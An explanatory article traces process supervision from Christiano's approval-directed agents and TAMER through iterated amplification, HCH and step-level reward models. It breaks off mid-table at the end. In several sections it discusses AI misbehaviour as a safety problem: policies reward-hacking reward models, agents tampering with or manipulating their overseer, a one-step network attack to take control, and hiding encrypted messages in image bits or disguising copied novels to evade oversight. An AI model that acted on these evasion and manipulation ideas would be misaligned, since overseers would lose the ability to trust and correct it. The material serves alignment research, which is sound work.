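# From approval-directed agents to step-level reward models: how process supervision developed

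## Rewarding outcomes, actions and reasoning steps

Process supervision trains an AI system on judgements of each step it takes, while outcome supervision, the more familiar method, trains it only on a judgement of the final result. The distinction applies to any system that acts in sequence, whether it plays chess, trades shares or solves a maths problem line by line. People worried about the safety of advanced AI took up the idea of judging single actions in the 2010s, because a system that optimises only for the result may reach it by means nobody wanted. Since about 2022 the term has mostly been used more narrowly, for training language models that reason in writing. The vocabulary in both cases comes from reinforcement learning.

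### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. In each situation the agent takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is a function that assigns a probability to each action available in a situation. Training changes the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. Unlike supervised learning, in which every training example includes the right answer, reinforcement learning does not tell the agent which action was right.

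A run with a natural end, such as one game of chess, is an *episode*. The agent's objective is the total reward over the episode, so an action can matter for more than the reward that comes straight after it. A sacrifice in chess loses a piece now and may win the game twenty moves later. The training method therefore needs a rule for how much of a late reward to credit to an early action, and the usual rule is a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. For the action at time *t*, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum

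G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where R_{t+1} is the reward right after the action, R_{t+2} the one after that, and so on. With γ = 1 every later reward counts in full. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the textbooks call such an agent *myopic*. A myopic chess player would never sacrifice anything, unless the reward for the sacrifice itself already reflected its worth.

### An adviser rated two ways

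Suppose a hospital trains an AI adviser, which recommends a blood test, then a drug, then a change of dose for one patient. Under outcome supervision, the hospital gives a reward of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. If the patient recovers and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the change of dose gets a credit of 1, the drug 0.9 and the blood test 0.81. The test gets this credit even if it was pointless, and a sensible test would have got no credit if the patient had died of something unrelated. This kind of luck should average out over thousands of patients, and the method relies on that.

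Under process supervision, a senior doctor rates each recommendation when the adviser makes it, before anyone knows how the patient will fare. The ratings might be 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The doctor bases each rating on the consequences they expect, since it's hard to judge a prescription any other way, but what later happens doesn't change the rating. Ought, a research organisation that built an AI research assistant called Elicit, makes the same distinction for a business adviser, saying that outcome supervision favours decisions that look good in hindsight, while process supervision favours decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance.

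There are reasonable arguments against rating steps at all. The standard advice in reinforcement learning is to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. The reward should specify what the designer wants and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. Outcome supervision also requires less expertise. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer chip design, where a developer can optimise a layout for power consumption and area without knowing how to lay out a chip, but would need expertise to rate each design decision.

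That advice assumes that someone can measure the real goal. If the hospital measures recovery with a questionnaire, the adviser gains from anything that improves the answers, including persuading patients to play down their symptoms. For some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over several decades, the outcome can't be measured in time to be useful. Uesato and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that seems right but incomplete: outcome supervision suits cases with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process supervision suits the rest.

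The distinction between process and outcome supervision is not the same as the one between supervised and reinforcement learning. An adviser that learns by imitating a good doctor's recommendations is under process supervision, though it receives no reward. If the hospital first removes every case in which the patient died and has the adviser imitate only the rest, the choice of examples reintroduces information about outcomes.

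### Reasoning steps as actions

A language model is a neural network, trained on a very large body of writing, that generates text one small piece at a time. The working it writes out before giving an answer is its *chain of thought*. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the problem plus whatever the model has written so far is the situation, the next step of reasoning is the action, and a complete solution is an episode. What counts as one step is a convention, and Uesato and colleagues used a line of text.

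Suppose a pack of three pens costs £2 and a model has to work out the cost of twelve pens. One solution has two steps, "twelve pens make four packs" and "four packs at £2 cost £8". Another starts the same way but continues "twelve minus four is eight, so £8". Both end at £8, so outcome supervision rewards them equally and gives the model some encouragement to subtract packs from pens. A person who marks each step would accept both steps of the first solution and reject the subtraction in the second.

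Marking the steps in a chain of thought supervises only the text that the model writes. Most of the computation behind that text happens inside the network, where the person marking the steps can't see it. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, particularly in domains where deception is possible. Someone who approves every step therefore can't be sure that the model used those steps to reach its answer.

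### Reward models

A training run can involve far more outputs than people could read. Developers therefore collect ratings or correctness labels for a sample of outputs and train another model, the *reward model*, to predict the label a new output would receive. When the label is simply "correct" or "incorrect", researchers also call the reward model a verifier.

Luo and colleagues, in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), give compact definitions of the two main types. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a question *q* and a full response *x*, and its output is the probability that the final answer is correct:

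p = ORM(q, x)

A process reward model (PRM) takes the question, the steps so far and one new step, and its output is the probability that the new step is correct:

p_t = PRM([q, x_{1:t−1}], x_t)

Labels for an ORM are easy to produce when an answer key exists, because the developer can sample many solutions from the policy and compare each final answer with the key. Individual steps have no such key, so much of the later technical work on PRMs has focused on getting step labels without human annotators.

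Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) can both score every step, so the number of scores doesn't reliably show which type a model is. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to score every step, but they labelled each step only by whether the whole solution ended in the right answer, so each score estimated the chance of eventual success. Their PRM also scored every step, but its labels came from people who had looked for the first serious mistake.

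### Selecting answers and training the policy

A reward model can be used for selection or for training. In *selection*, the policy writes many answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer without changing the policy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared reward models this way, sometimes with 500 or more candidate solutions to choose from. In *training*, the score serves as the reward, and each round of learning shifts the policy towards whatever scores well.

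The difference between selection and training matters because every reward model makes mistakes. Selection can only pick from what the policy already writes, so a mistake does harm when one of the candidates triggers it, which is more likely with more candidates. Training repeatedly pushes the policy towards higher scores, so the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, even ones it would hardly ever have written before. This is usually called reward hacking. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on step-level training for language models, policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic errors in the PRM without reasoning any better, which makes a PRM a doubtful choice as the main source of reward.

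Good results from selection are therefore weak evidence about training. A PRM that very reliably picks the best of 500 solutions may still work badly as a reward over a hundred thousand training updates. Some methods combine selection and training. In *expert iteration*, the developer repeatedly selects the best answers and trains the policy to imitate them.

### Three questions for every proposal

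Proposals called process supervision, and the earlier ones that led to it, differ mainly on three questions.

A rating may cover a final result, a single action, a single reasoning step, or everything up to and including the current step. The last two are easy to confuse. Luo and colleagues define a process reward model (PRM) as scoring the new step. In the labels Uesato and colleagues collected, every step after the first major mistake counted as incorrect, even if it would have been fine by itself.

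The rating can come from a person, a person using AI tools, a learned model or an ordinary computer program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases much of its argument on the difference between the last two. A policy can game a process reward model (PRM), as it can any learned reward. The paper's alternative is a programmatic check, which the system derives from each component's declared input and output types. Such a check needs no step labels and persuasive wording can't affect its result, but it covers only what a program can test, which excludes whether a medical recommendation is sound. The basis for a rating also matters, because a person marking a reasoning step may be judging the step itself or going by the final outcome. Uesato and colleagues note that the resulting labels can look the same.

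Even when every rating covers a single step, an adviser can have an incentive to influence the rater if its actions get credit for later ratings. The discount factor γ sets how much credit they get. Take the doctor's ratings again, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. If the hospital trains each recommendation on its own rating alone (γ = 0), the blood test gets 0.9. If the hospital keeps γ = 0.9, the blood test gets 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.8, or about 1.91, and more than half of that comes from the ratings of other recommendations. The adviser then stands to gain from early moves that raise later ratings, such as winning the doctor's trust so that the doctor checks less carefully.

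Safety researchers call this kind of behaviour *tampering*, which means influencing the feedback mechanism to get better feedback. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is rewarded for total user satisfaction and may learn to nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They argue that if people rate each action separately, a later change in the users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't push the assistant towards causing it. Such a change could still happen by accident. The argument also depends on the γ = 0 condition, or something with the same effect.

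Credit for later events can also come from the labels. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains a process reward model (PRM) to predict a score for the step itself plus a discounted reward for whether the solution, continued from that step, ended in a correct answer. Combining the two is useful in mathematics, where a valid step may not help solve the problem. But a policy trained on such a score is also rewarded for outcomes, even though the model is called a process reward model.

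### The main dates

- **2014:** Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect an overseer would rate highest after long consideration.
- **2018:** Christiano and colleagues published iterated amplification, in which the overseer gets help from copies of the AI system under training.
- **2020:** Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind formalised the argument that feedback on single actions can remove the incentive to tamper.
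- **2021:** Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by way of summaries of their parts.
- **2022:** Ought made the case for supervising process in April, and Uesato and colleagues tested process against outcome supervision on maths word problems in November.
- **2023:** Lightman and colleagues reported that a reward model trained on step labels selected correct maths solutions more reliably than its outcome-trained rivals.
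- **2025:** The idea acquired another name, MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", as Steven Byrnes records in an update to his post *Thoughts on process based supervision*.

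## Approval-directed agents: choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

In 2014 most people writing about long-term AI safety assumed that powerful systems would pursue goals, and asked how to make sure those goals were good. On 1 December that year, Paul Christiano published a proposal for a different kind of agent. It takes whatever action its overseer (the person or system whose judgement guides it) would rate most highly. The explanatory website Arbital keeps a copy of the proposal under the title *Approval directed agents*.

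### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's example has two characters: Hugh, a person, and Arthur, an AI agent. For every action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If r_H(a) is the rating Hugh would give action *a* after long thought, Arthur's choice is

a* = argmax_a E[r_H(a)]

where argmax_a means "the action *a* that makes the following quantity largest" and E is the expected value, given what Arthur knows. A goal-directed agent instead chooses

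a* = argmax_a E[U(outcome of a)]

where U, the utility function, assigns a number to each way the world might turn out.

Both rules maximise something, and Hugh cares about consequences too. Christiano advises him to rate one action above another if he expects it to turn out better. But an approval-directed agent's choice depends on Hugh's forecasts of the consequences, not its own. Suppose Arthur correctly foresees that a strange plan would lead to a result Hugh would love, and that Hugh would still reject the plan after hours of thought. A goal-directed agent with Hugh's values would carry out the plan, and an approval-directed agent wouldn't.

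One reader complained that this only moves the difficulty. People endorse actions because of the goals those actions serve, the reader argued, so Arthur still has to model Hugh's goals. Christiano agreed, and replied that the point was to move the difficulty into Arthur's predictions of what Hugh would approve. This helps if AI systems get better at prediction as they improve, which Christiano expected.

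### The lesser of two abilities

When an approval-directed Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think good, which may not be the best moves. Suppose Arthur calculates that a queen sacrifice would win. If Hugh would study the position and still see only a lost queen, he would rate the move low, so Arthur plays something else. Arthur can also miss a move that Hugh would have recognised as brilliant, because it can't work out that Hugh would approve. Christiano therefore concludes that Arthur's decisions are limited by the less capable of the two.

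The rule for choosing actions refers to a hypothetical version of the overseer, Hugh. The real Hugh rates nothing and does not have to be present while many copies of the agent, Arthur, predict what he would say. The hypothetical Hugh can think for longer than any real person could, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Arthur does not have to simulate him. Even a weak learner can learn that Hugh disapproves of actions that take control away from him.

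Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions than chess moves. Christiano suggests rating how the program explores the game tree, the branching set of possible continuations, instead of the move it finally picks. Although Hugh's judgment limits each decision, a program that makes billions of small choices a second, each of which he would approve on reflection, could be much smarter than he is. This is the closest the 2014 essay comes to the later practice of grading each step in a chain of thought.

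Arthur could also increase Hugh's resources over time by helping to design a better overseer or by advising the current one. Christiano later developed this suggestion into iterated amplification.

### Why the ratings have to be graded

Hugh's simplest option is to rate the best action 1 and all others 0. This works if Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings exactly, because Arthur then does what Hugh would tell it to do. It fails when Arthur is uncertain about the ratings.

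In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose the alternative is a detour that takes ten minutes longer. The table gives Arthur's expected ratings under the simple scheme and under a graded one. The graded ratings are illustrative.

| Scheme and action | Rating if the bridge holds (99%) | Rating if it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
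|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action only: detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded: detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Under the simple scheme, Arthur crosses the bridge because a needless detour is rated as low as driving into the river. Stopping to inspect the bridge has an even lower expected rating of 0, because someone who already knows whether the bridge is safe would never consider it the best action.

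Under the graded scheme, Arthur takes the detour. If the chance of collapse were 1 in 10,000, crossing would have an expected rating of 0.9999 and Arthur would cross, so the choice now depends on the size of the risk. The scheme's weakness is that it rates a fatal accident and a ten-minute delay on the same scale. The detour's expected rating is only 0.009 higher, so an error of 0.01 in Arthur's predictions could reverse the decision.

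Christiano also suggests that Hugh rate the action by what Arthur knew when choosing it. Hugh would then rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. If Arthur had a 1% doubt, Hugh would give crossing a low rating even if he himself was sure the bridge would hold. The ratings of the two actions can then differ widely, but Hugh has to find out what Arthur believes. Christiano recommends using both remedies.

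### Would a weaker overseer be enough?

Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for specifying what is good by describing how to find out, instead of writing down the answer. Christiano thinks the most credible proposals for a powerful agent's goals all do this. But if the method judges outcomes, the judge must be able to evaluate whole futures. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano points out that such a future might last billions of years and contain worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To judge it, we might first have to become very different and much wiser people.

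Christiano argues that to judge a single action, an overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows, and nothing more. In his example, one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond, and an AI system called Arthur has evidence that makes A 70% likely. An overseer who kept investigating until they found the diamond would rate the right box 1 and the other 0, so Arthur would expect ratings of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and choose A. An overseer with only Arthur's evidence would also rate A higher, so the extra investigation doesn't change Arthur's choice.

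Real people, helped by AI systems, might be able to judge at that level. Their ratings could then serve as training data, and nobody would have to define an ideal process of reflection. Christiano said this changed his approach from very speculative to something people could build at the time.

Approval-directed agents rest on the doubtful premise that the overseer can learn everything the agent knows. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, uses two examples to show that being smarter than the agent doesn't guarantee this. In one, an AI system that writes novels copies an existing book and disguises the copying with a simple rewriting scheme. The system may be much less intelligent than its human overseer, but copying a book is easier than discovering which book it copied.

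In the other example, a system produces pictures of cats and hides messages in their least significant bits. It encrypts the messages with a third party's public key, so only that party can read them. An overseer without the private key can't tell these pictures from innocent ones, however intelligent it is. Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that the agent should produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the books a novel draws on. They say it isn't clear what such reports should contain to also expose kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

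### Avoiding lock-in

A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal has no reason to correct it, since the goal is right by the agent's own standard. Christiano also worries about less obvious design choices, such as the agent's *prior* (its starting assumptions about the world), its decision theory and how it treats infinite quantities. An agent that reasons from a bad prior may never discover the error.

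An approval-directed agent locks in far fewer of its designers' choices. In a situation nobody foresaw, it does what the overseer would approve of. If its decision theory recommends a repugnant action, the overseer would reject it. The agent will also look for and fix flaws in its own design if the overseer wants that.

Christiano derives obedience to a shutdown command in the same way. An agent told to switch off does so if its operators would rate shutting down more highly, even if it believes it could serve them better by staying on. Honesty should follow too, because the supervisors wouldn't want the agent to lie to them. A 2026 post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, restates this hope but warns that it is much harder to achieve than it sounds.

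This argument depends on the overseer's judgement, as Christiano acknowledges. He writes that approval-direction produces cautious behaviour but leaves the human to work out how a reasoner should account for its own possible errors. The overseer also approves any change of overseer, and one reader pointed out that a manipulator could talk the overseer into handing over the role.

### Failing gracefully

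If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and would only glance at actions before rating them, Christiano expects the agent to do half-hearted work. It wouldn't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values with full force, as an agent with a badly specified goal might, and it would have no motive to hide the problem unless Hugh approved of hiding it. Somebody would notice the poor work and fix the ratings.

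Christiano makes similar claims about other mistakes. If Arthur misunderstands Hugh, it will probably be useless rather than hostile. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of its ability goes to waste. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, a later essay on systems that work from their users' short-term preferences, Christiano adds that an agent needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. In a comment on the Arbital page, he reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI alignment, objected to this optimism because of how a human-predicting model would generalise.

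The agent will probably fail more badly the more actions it considers, because a flawed model of Hugh, like any flawed reward model, does more harm when there are more candidates. Even a perfect model of Hugh wouldn't solve this, because Hugh makes mistakes too. Christiano concedes that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them.

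### Approval inside the agent

Predicting Hugh's ratings is hard, and Arthur might do it in a goal-directed way, running a calculation because the result will improve the prediction. It would then have an internal goal. Christiano therefore proposes applying the rule to Arthur's thinking as well as its outward actions, so that Arthur runs a calculation only if Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly. Arthur then wouldn't look for flaws in Hugh's judgement, because Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for them.

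Taken literally, the proposal would prevent Arthur from ever acting. To decide whether Hugh would approve of a calculation, Arthur has to do further calculations, which Hugh would also have to approve of. At some point the computer moves a number from one register to another only because that is the next instruction. Christiano accepts this and points out that goal-directed programs also consist, at the lowest level, of instructions that have no goal. A programmer or a learning process chooses low-level routines because they tend to produce approved behaviour, and the routines run without any reasoning about approval.

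Several readers doubted that this solves anything. One said that it only moves Hugh's errors down a level. Christiano replied that trouble arises only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one. Someone would still have to build an agent without such a level. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a set of notes on the debate, Rice asks whether approval-directed agents are possible or turn out to be goal-directed.

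In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano distinguishes two standards for judging an internal decision. Under the first, a decision is better the more it raises the rating of the final action. Under the second, which he had proposed in 2014 and prefers where designers can manage it, each internal decision gets its own rating. Ordinary neural network training is closer to the first standard, because it adjusts the network's internal settings by working back from the output. Christiano thought even the first standard wouldn't obviously cause harm, since the overseer would still rate any bad final action badly.

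### Would Arthur manipulate Hugh?

The most detailed objection concerned a version of the proposal in which Arthur learns Hugh's ratings from examples. At each time step, Arthur predicts the rating of every available action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Hugh may later rate any action from any time step, including actions Arthur didn't take. Christiano compared Arthur with AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that maximises its total future reward, and claimed that Arthur, unlike AIXI, would not try to manipulate the ratings.

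A reader answered that Arthur looked just like a myopic AIXI (γ = 0), which would still take any single action that corrupted the next rating. It might seize the terminal where Hugh types, or show him an argument that twisted his values. Christiano replied that a takeover has to succeed within one step, which gives the agent far fewer options. The reader objected that one step could be enough to launch a network attack that cut Hugh off at once and took control later.

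Christiano's main reply was that an action can affect its own rating both by being what Hugh, the overseer, rates and by changing Hugh. AIXI counts both effects, while Arthur, the approval-directed agent, counts only the first. To do this, Arthur needs ratings of actions it didn't take.

In his example, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates another action, Y, 0.1 higher than X. Without X's influence, Hugh might rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6.

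| State of Hugh | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Not influenced by X | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Influenced by X | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximises its next reward does X, because it would receive a rating of 0.7 after X and 0.6 after Y. Arthur instead compares the two ratings within each row. Y is rated 0.1 higher than X in both rows, so Arthur does Y whatever it believes about Hugh's state.

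The example works because the influence doesn't change the order of Hugh's ratings. When the reader pressed the case in which it does, Christiano considered an agent with two options, to hack Hugh's mind or to do nothing. Suppose the unhacked Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.9 and hacking at 0.1, and the hacked Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.1 and hacking at 1. If *p* is the probability Arthur assigns to Hugh being hacked, the expected ratings are

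nothing: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p

hack: 0.1(1 − p) + 1p = 0.1 + 0.9p

Hacking gets the higher rating when *p* is above about 0.47. (Christiano's comment swaps the two weights, apparently by mistake, since his conclusion follows only from this order.) But whether Hugh gets hacked depends on what Arthur does, so *p* is Arthur's forecast of its own behaviour. If Arthur expects to leave Hugh alone, doing nothing has the higher rating, and if it expects to hack him, hacking does, so either forecast comes true. Christiano acknowledged that the rule doesn't determine which happens and thought it would depend on lower-level parts of the agent.

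He relied more on other protections. Designers can keep each action too small to contain a whole takeover. They can also define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. This sets *p* to 0, so Arthur compares 0.9 with 0.1 and leaves Hugh alone.

Defining approval this way removes the agent's incentive to change Hugh by carrying out an action, but Hugh still has to hear about the action to rate it. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano says that an agent trained on ratings would have an incentive to propose actions whose descriptions alone distort the reader's judgement. He adds that some safety researchers consider this problem fatal to the approach. Later research on decoupled approval and MONA started from the idea of removing the incentive to change the rater by acting.

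### Other problems Christiano listed

Christiano ended the essay with three main concerns. He wasn't sure that an approval-directed agent without an extremely powerful overseer would be as useful as a goal-directed one. He also wasn't sure that people could define approval through examples alone. He was cautiously optimistic about both. He thought the most important question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

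He also worried that a person who deliberates for years inside a thought experiment might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they are living in a simulation. He therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk in normal conditions.

A mistake in specifying the overseer could be more dangerous. If the designers accidentally specified someone other than Hugh, that overseer would have a motive to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, so that Hugh would not notice and fix the error. Christiano thought a failed attempt to specify Hugh was unlikely to produce another overseer as intelligent as Hugh. He was less confident about learning from examples, where an outsider might enter false ratings. Arthur might even act on ratings that it expected an outsider to enter later, and those actions could give the outsider the opportunity to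 enter them.

### Black-box search and the later scheme

In 2014 Christiano doubted that black-box search, a common approach to AI, could produce approval-directed agents. Developers using it try out many agents and keep those that behave well in tests, without controlling how they work inside. He gave three reasons for his doubt. Data on approval are scarce. The search shapes the agent's internal workings to maximise whatever measure the developers use. And an agent that earns approval in tests may not do so elsewhere, much as evolution selected people for reproduction without making them reliable maximisers of it.

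He later added a note withdrawing the section's conclusion. He now thought people could probably build approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search or with stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. His priority became making the proposal work in that setting or understanding exactly what prevented it. Another note to the essay applied the idea to systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, which he considered closest to learning from examples. Because neural networks learn this way, the change greatly widened the range of systems the proposal could cover. The notes don't resolve his earlier worry about how such training affects an agent's internal workings.

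A later proposal described a training scheme in which the system usually carries out the action its learning algorithm chooses. Occasionally, at random, it sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1 with the help of other AI systems. The algorithm is trained to choose actions that would score highly if the operator reviewed them. In a fuller version, the operator also uses a second algorithm and more AI assistants to look for faults in what the first one proposes. The scheme replaces the hypothetical Hugh with a real person who has limited time, and Christiano described it as code that someone could write immediately.

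He would count the scheme a success if approval-directed agents could do any task that other AI could do, at not much greater cost and in a way the operator was happy with. He expected early versions to perform poorly. For example, a drone can learn to fly from the results of its attempts, but it's much harder to build one that can explain to an operator why a particular motor movement was right.

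### Earlier agents that learned from human ratings

Agents that chose whatever a person would rate highest already existed. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, published *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a framework in which a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict those signals and takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone had the agent ignore later rewards, reasoning that the trainer would already have taken an action's long-term effects into account. Their *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) describes the trainer's signal as a direct label on recent behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to spread credit for a late reward over earlier actions.

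Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers, four of whom had no computer science background. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The fastest earlier learning program they found had reached 50 lines after 120 games. But TAMER hardly improved after that, while the best earlier program cleared more than 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games of training. Knox and Stone attributed this plateau mainly to how their algorithm updated its model. In 2009 they also said they expected a TAMER agent's performance to be limited by the information its teacher provides, similar to the limit Christiano described for Arthur.

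Taylor and colleagues name TAMER as an early framework for studying approval-directed agents. Most of what Christiano added was outside the decision rule. Knox and Stone designed TAMER so that people without programming skills could train agents quickly, and its ratings came from real people watching the screen. Christiano's proposal uses the ratings that Hugh, the overseer, would give after long thought, and it aims to keep agents safe as they become more capable. He also extended approval to the agent's internal decisions.

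The two also differ in which actions get a rating. A TAMER trainer rates what the agent has just done. If some action put the trainer in a generous mood, that action would get a higher rating, and the agent would learn to repeat it. Christiano's reply to the manipulation objection also requires ratings of the actions Arthur didn't take. Knox and Stone had little reason to worry about manipulation in Tetris, since an agent that only places blocks has few ways to influence the trainer, who can judge each placement at a glance.

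## Iterated amplification: strengthening the overseer along with the agent

An approval-directed agent is only as safe as its overseer's judgement, and an overseer who knows less than the agent may approve a copied novel as original work. On 21 December 2014, three weeks after his first proposal, Paul Christiano suggested using copies of the agent to help the overseer. When Hugh, the overseer, has to rate an action by Arthur, the agent, he can ask another copy of Arthur for help. Hugh oversees that copy too, and can consult another while he does so. Arthur is a poor adviser at first, but its advice improves as it learns from Hugh's ratings. Later ratings therefore come from a more capable pair, and Arthur learns from those too.

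Christiano hoped that someone who thinks for a long time could oversee an agent slightly smarter than themselves, and that repeating this process could make the agent smarter in small steps. He later developed the idea into a general training method called *iterated amplification*.

### Building the overseer

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) aim the method at tasks that no single person can do or judge well. One example is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. An AI system that learned from people's judgements would inherit their mistakes, and one that learned from results would have to wait ten years for each new data point.

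In *amplification*, the human expert, H, asks one copy of the current agent to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their costs and another to look for risks. Each of these questions is split further, for example into the costs of construction and of maintenance. H then combines the answers and makes the value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, because the method has no other source for them. Since there is no answer key, the agent has to learn what counts as a good answer from how H splits questions and combines replies.

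*Distillation* then trains one fast agent to do what H and the staff did slowly. The new agent replaces the old copies, H can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If A_n is the agent after *n* rounds, then

A_{n+1} = Distill(Amplify(H, A_n))

where Amplify(H, A_n) is H working with several copies of A_n.

The first agent, A_0, answers at random, so H effectively works alone and A_1 learns to answer what H can. Suppose H always consults two copies and distillation loses nothing. Then A_1 does the work of one person, A_2 the work of three (H and two copies of A_1), A_3 the work of seven, and A_n the work of 2^n − 1. With ten copies instead of two, A_10 does the work of about 1.1 billion people, each with only a short time to think.

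AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned in a similar way. A slow search through possible continuations improved on a neural network's moves, and the network then learned to play the improved moves directly. AlphaZero's search could rely on the rules for winning, whereas amplification has no such outside objective. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the single agent can still learn from them.

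### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano gave the idealised limit of this process a name in January 2016. Imagine that Hugh has a question-answering machine, and that the machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. This is *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested. As an equation,

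HCH(Q) = H's answer to Q, when H can put questions to HCH

HCH replaces the single long deliberation of the 2014 proposal with an enormous number of short ones. Nobody could build it, but Christiano thought it was the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

If every Hugh passes on his question unchanged, none of them ever answers it. The process finishes if each question Hugh asks is easier than the one he received, because the questions eventually become easy enough to answer directly. Without that condition, the equation can have several solutions. One reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. If every Hugh in the tree gave it, the equation would hold. Christiano agreed that designers would have to rule out such solutions themselves.

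Another reader asked how much a tree like this could achieve with ten levels of people, each with one day and ten questions to put to the level below, which again comes to about 1.1 billion people. Christiano guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass each other references to material they hadn't read in full. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

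### Copying the overseer or winning its approval

"Distil" can mean two different things, and Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats them as separate proposals. In *imitative amplification*, the new agent learns to give the answer that the amplified overseer would have given:

A_{n+1}(Q) ≈ Amplify(H, A_n)(Q)

In *approval-based amplification*, it learns to give the answer that the amplified overseer would rate highest:

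A_{n+1}(Q) = argmax_a E[r_n(Q, a)]

where r_n(Q, a) is the rating that Amplify(H, A_n) gives to answer *a*.

The approval formula is the 2014 decision rule with H with a staff as the rater, instead of Hugh after long thought. The imitation formula keeps the overseer from 2014 but not the rule, because an imitative agent doesn't compare its options by what anyone would think of them. Hubinger says in a footnote that approval-based amplification, with a check that the agent is myopic, could produce approval-directed agents.

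Suppose a city asks how to shorten journeys across town. On its own, the amplified overseer would propose a bus lane, which it rates 0.7. It would rate a tram 0.9 but would never have thought of it. It would rate a monorail 0.95 because it would miss a serious error in the cost estimate. The imitative agent proposes the bus lane. The approval-based agent proposes the monorail if it can find that plan, and the tram if it can't.

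The main argument for approval is that people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. Hubinger thinks approval could give a richer training signal than imitation and lead to ideas that no human would have come up with. He also warns that it directly rewards the agent for fooling H, and that a persuasive bad idea may go undetected for a long time.

With unlimited data, computing power and training time, imitative amplification converges to HCH, which consists entirely of people, while approval-based amplification converges to a tree that alternates people with models. Each model in that tree tries to win the approval of a person who is consulting an older model. Trusting the tree therefore requires claims about every model in it, whereas trusting HCH requires only claims about people. Hubinger describes a variant of approval-based amplification that converges to HCH.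 H writes down an answer before seeing the model's, then rates the model's answer by how close it comes to H's own, so approval measures imitation.

Christiano's intuition in 2016 was that a version of HCH built from approval-maximising agents could probably be as capable as the underlying learning algorithm, while a version built from predictions of the human probably couldn't. Using predictions therefore gives up some capability in exchange for a clearer account of where the behaviour comes from.

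### Five puzzles and a program in the human's place

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used imitation to train an agent, X, on five kinds of puzzle, each about a large body of facts such as a table or a network. H was a short computer program, not a person, with a fixed rule for splitting each kind of question. X received all the facts, while H never saw them together. H could ask simple factual questions and always got a correct reply, but had to ask X everything else.

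| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Decisions collected from H |
|---|---|---|---|
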